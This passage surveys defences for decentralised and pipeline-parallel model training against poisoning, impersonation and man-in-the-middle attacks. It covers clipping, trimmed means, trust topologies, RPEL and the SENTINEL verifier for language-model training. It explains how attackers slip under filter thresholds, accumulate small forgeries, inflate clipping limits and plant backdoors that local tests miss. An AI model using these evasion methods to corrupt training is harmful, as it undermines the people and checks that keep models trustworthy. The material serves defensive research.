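Suppose a peer has a value of 0.2 for one parameter, three honest neighbours send 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, and a fourth neighbour is an impersonator. The average of the four honest values is 0.35. The table shows the merged value with *δ* = 0.5 and *b* = 1.

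| Impersonator sends | Plain average | Clipping | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14.4 | 3.16 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| 0.7 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| −14 | −2.52 | 0.22 | 0.30 |

Both filters stop the extreme forgeries, but neither removes the attacker's influence. By choosing what it sends, the attacker can still place the trimmed mean anywhere from 0.30 to 0.40.

The trimmed mean needs at least 2*b* + 1 values to drop *b* from each end. In a simple ring, a peer has only its own value and one other, so it cannot trim even one from each end. Clipping works there because it limits how far the received model can be from the peer's own to a distance *δ*. If the peer then averages the two with equal weight, one forgery can move its model by at most *δ*/2.

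More neighbours help only if most of them are honest. *Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks* (2026) analyses several filters, including clipping and the trimmed mean, and finds that their error depends on the largest share of poisoned neighbours around any honest peer. A filter can therefore fail to protect a peer even when the network has few attackers overall.

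Clipping also needs a suitable threshold, *δ*. El Mrini, Farhadkhani and Guerraoui (2025), in *Robust and Efficient Collaborative Learning*, point out that the original theory of self-centred clipping uses a threshold that a peer could calculate only if it knew who the attackers were. The original work also offers a practical threshold based on how much the received models differ, but its theory does not cover it. Raynal and Troncoso found that attackers could almost triple this practical threshold by sending models that increased the differences.

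Even a test on local data can favour the attacker. Sinha and colleagues study peers on noisy radio links, where every honest model picks up small errors as it travels around the ring. An attacker that knows the honest models can average them, which cancels much of the noise, and then change one parameter greatly. That change hardly affects the loss, so the forged model may rank above every honest one.

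Before ranking the received models by loss, the system checks whether each model's difference from their median is concentrated in a few parameters. It subtracts the median from each model and divides the largest remaining difference by the typical one. For a model with 10,000 parameters, random noise gives a ratio of about 4.3, and a change to a single parameter gives up to 100. The system rejects models with a ratio above about 10.7. The peer then averages the *b* remaining models with the lowest loss. In the experiments, this system was far more accurate than an older one that keeps only the best model, although much of the older system's inaccuracy came from radio noise rather than the attackers.

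Filters can also discard useful information when every peer is honest. If five honest peers have values of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 5, their average is 1.28, but the trimmed mean is 0.40. The fifth peer may have had unusual data from which the others could have learned. Yang, Shi and Li (2025) study how filters reduce accuracy in systems without attackers in *On the Tension between Byzantine Robustness and No-Attack Accuracy in Distributed Learning*. They also prove limits on how fast training can converge with such filters, and these limits show the same conflict between robustness and accuracy.

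### Does filtering remove what peers could learn?

Raynal and Troncoso make a stronger claim. They argue that a peer can learn from others only if it also accepts some risk of manipulation, which makes these filters unsuitable for medicine or self-driving cars. For filters based on distance, such as clipping, the argument goes as follows:

1. Suppose a peer's filter accepts every harmless model and rejects every harmful one.
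2. To set it up, the peer must have known which reference model, measure of distance and threshold separate the two.
3. With that knowledge, the peer could try out models near the reference until it found a good one.
4. It could therefore produce a good model alone and has nothing to learn from the others.

The third step assumes the peer has unlimited time to search for a good model. Raynal and Troncoso acknowledge that the search is inefficient, and for a network with a million parameters it would never finish. A peer that can recognise a good model but cannot find one therefore still benefits from receiving it. The step also treats harmless models as useful. A copy of the peer's own model does little harm but teaches the peer nothing, so a filter could be perfectly safe without containing the knowledge the argument depends on.

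The first step requires a perfect filter, and no practical filter is perfect. With an imperfect filter, an attacker can stay just inside the threshold *δ* in every round and push the model in the same direction each time. After *τ* rounds, it may have moved the model by up to *τδ*. A smaller *δ* slows the attacker, but it also slows learning from honest peers.

Raynal and Troncoso tested this with 20 peers, two of them malicious, on handwritten digits. With *δ* = 0.5, the attackers made little progress in 50 rounds, but the peers learned nothing even when everyone was honest. With *δ* = 5, honest peers learned quickly, but attackers could gain almost full control of the honest peers' models. At *δ* = 1, both learning and manipulation were incomplete.

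A peer that tests received models on its own data can judge them accurately if those data represent the whole task well, but then it can also train a good model alone. If its data miss part of the task, it could learn that part from other peers' models, but it cannot judge how well they perform on it. For example, a hospital that has never treated a certain disease cannot tell whether a received model diagnoses it correctly.

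In an experiment with ten honest peers, a peer holding a tenth of the data wrongly accepted about a third of the harmful updates. An update counted as harmful if it failed the peer's acceptance test when that test was run on the full dataset. The experiment does not show how much harm the accepted updates did, and many may have failed only narrowly.

The argument is weaker when peers have varied data but too little of it, because testing one finished model takes far less data than training it. About 400 representative examples are enough to estimate a model's error rate to within five percentage points, however many parameters it has, while training a good model may take many thousands. A peer with 400 such examples could therefore reject seriously bad models and still learn a lot from other peers. It would miss small losses of quality. It would also miss a backdoor, because its test data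 would not contain the hidden mark that activates it.

Raynal and Troncoso did not test filters that combine distance with behaviour, but they expect the same conflict there. Sinha and colleagues combine the two in their system, which they tested against random models and the single-parameter attack but not against an attacker that adapts to both filters at once. Raynal and Troncoso also accept that the remaining risk may be acceptable for some uses, such as advertising.

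### Accepting models only from trusted peers

A peer can also decide whether to accept a model based on who sent it. In 2023, Jamroga and colleagues proposed trust topologies, in which arrows between peers show who trusts whom. They call these topologies "central to mitigating" both man-in-the-middle and impersonation attacks, but their four-page abstract describes them as work in progress and reports no results.

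Accepting models only from trusted peers helps against an impersonator only if the receiver already distrusted the peer being impersonated, because the impersonator inherits that peer's trust. Trusting the direct sender is also not enough. Peer 4 may trust peer 3, but peer 3's merged model may contain a forgery from peer 2, so peer 4 would also have to trust peer 3's choice of sources.

The abstract applies trust to a ring, where each peer has only one source. If a peer distrusts that source, it receives nothing. The ring then becomes a chain, and improvements can no longer travel all the way round.

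Trust in the sender does little against misdelivery. Suppose peer 1 trusts peers 2 and 4, and the man-in-the-middle gives it a model that peer 2 meant for peer 3:

- Without signatures, peer 1 assumes that the model came from peer 4 and accepts it.
- With signatures that cover only the sender's name, it learns that peer 2 made the model. It trusts peer 2, so it accepts the model anyway.
- If the signed message also names the recipient, peer 1 rejects the model, and its trust in peer 2 makes no difference.

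Trust would change the outcome only in the second case, and only if peer 1 distrusted peer 2. An old copy from a trusted peer passes for the same reason, unless the message also proves when the peer sent it.

### Pulling models from random peers

RPEL, a method by El Mrini and colleagues, avoids a fixed topology. In each round, every peer requests models from a few randomly chosen peers and combines them with a filter, which is a trimmed mean in the experiments. An attacker can therefore send its model only to peers that request it. This limit matters most against Byzantine nodes that would otherwise flood the network, whereas the impersonator in the formal ring already sends only when its role allows.

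The number of attackers a peer asks for models varies by chance. With 100 peers, ten of them malicious, a peer that asks 15 others reaches 1.5 attackers on average. But 90 honest peers make 18,000 of these random selections in 200 rounds, and some selections include several more attackers than average. El Mrini and colleagues therefore prepare for seven malicious models among 16 (the peer's own and the 15 it receives), which still leaves an honest majority.

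The number of peers sampled hardly needs to grow with the network. In simulations of 100,000 peers, 10% of them malicious, sampling 30 was enough for an honest majority throughout 200 rounds. The simulations covered only the choice of peers, because training so many models would have required too many resources. A direct calculation gives about a 6% chance that at least one honest peer ever faces a malicious majority, so the protection is strong but not certain.

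Their theory also bears on the objection of Raynal and Troncoso. It allows up to *b̂* attackers among the *s* peers that each peer asks, and describes two sources of remaining error after *T* rounds:

√((*b̂* + 1)*σ*² / ((*s* + 1)*T*)) + (*b̂* + 1)*G*² / (*s* + 1)

Here *σ*² measures the randomness of training on small batches, and *G*² measures how much the peers' training objectives differ. The *σ*² term shrinks as training continues, but the *G*² term does not. Attackers can therefore do lasting damage mainly where honest peers have different things to learn from each other, which partly supports the objection. Peers with similar data can pool it with much less risk. The formula only limits how far training ends from a flat spot of the loss function, so the model could still contain a backdoor.

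RPEL assumes that every peer can reach every other and choose among them uniformly at random. In large networks, peers know only a short list of contacts, which attackers can manipulate. *AUPE* (2026) describes how malicious peers become over-represented in honest peers' lists, and notes that one existing defence weakens once more than 20% of peers are malicious. *Hopper* (2026) reports that AUPE's method improves the lists but does not make them uniform again within 10,000 rounds. If attackers made up 30% of the contacts in the network of 100,000 peers, instead of 10%, more than 500 honest peers would face a malicious majority in every round.

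A man-in-the-middle could also undermine RPEL by blocking answers. Suppose a peer asks 15 others for their models, and 11 send honest models and four send forged ones. If the attacker blocks eight of the honest models, the peer is left with four honest models, including its own, and four forged ones. A trimmed mean can no longer protect it, even though every model that arrived had a valid signature.

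### Trusted checkers in the training of large models

*SENTINEL*, by Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026), protects training in which a language model too large for one machine is split across many. The machines, called workers, are arranged in groups, and each group holds a few of the model's layers. Workers pass intermediate results forwards from group to group and corrections backwards. They never send a whole model, so the tests peers usually run on each other's models do not apply.

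SENTINEL routes all messages between stages through trusted verifiers. Each verifier keeps a running average of earlier messages and measures how far each new one is from that average. It sets limits on this distance using the spread of recent honest distances. For example, if the middle half of the distances lies between 0.8 and 1.2, with a median of 1.0, the standard rule flags a message whose distance differs from the median by at least 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6. SENTINEL adjusts the factor of 1.5 during training. Five violations or a single extreme one lead to a ban, but a long run of clean messages removes a violation from the count.

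In tests on a model with 0.6 billion parameters, SENTINEL detected every worker that sent results from 100 steps earlier. It missed attacks that reversed the signs of some of the backward corrections, but these did much less damage. A similar check might help peers notice when a man-in-the-middle delivers a stale model. Dolatabadi and colleagues prove that attacks below a fixed threshold can shift the result only by an amount proportional to that threshold. This still allows a small, targeted change, and they name backdoors as a separate threat.

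Detection was less reliable in some larger tests. When training a model with 1.2 billion parameters, fewer than four in ten of the workers that SENTINEL flagged for sending old results were malicious. With a model of about 4 billion parameters and 176 workers, SENTINEL found 69% of the attackers, and the final loss was close to that of a run without attacks.

The method assumes honest workers in the first and last stages, an initial period without attacks, and an honest majority in every stage. It also needs verifiers that everyone trusts, which a network of personal valets does not have. A verifier sits where a man-in-the-middle would, so an attacker who took one over could withhold, redirect or change everything that passed through it.

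### The protections side by side

In the table, an "outsider" is an impersonator without the replaced peer's key, and a "member" is one that has it.

| Protection | Man-in-the-middle | Impersonator |
|---|---|---|
| Signature with the sender's name | Exposes models from an unexpected sender | Stops an outsider, but not a member |
| Recipient's name in the signed message | Stops misdelivery | Does not stop a member |
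| Round number or challenge in the signed message | Stops replays | Does not stop a member |
| Timeout | Ends the wait, but the model is still missing | No effect, because the impersonator always sends |
| More incoming links | Help if the attacker leaves some links alone | Give filters honest models for comparison |
| Testing the merged model on local data | Catches stale or incompatible models that do visible harm | Catches clearly bad forgeries, but not backdoors |
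| Clipping | Limits the effect of each wrong model | Limits the effect of each forgery, but small ones can add up |
| Trimmed mean | Works if most incoming models are the right ones | Works if most incoming models are honest |
| Trust in the sender | Little use without signatures | Works only if the receiver already distrusts the replaced peer |
| Pulling from random peers | Does not stop withholding | Limits how many peers a forgery reaches directly |
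| Trusted verifiers | May catch stale messages | Catch large deviations, but miss some small ones |
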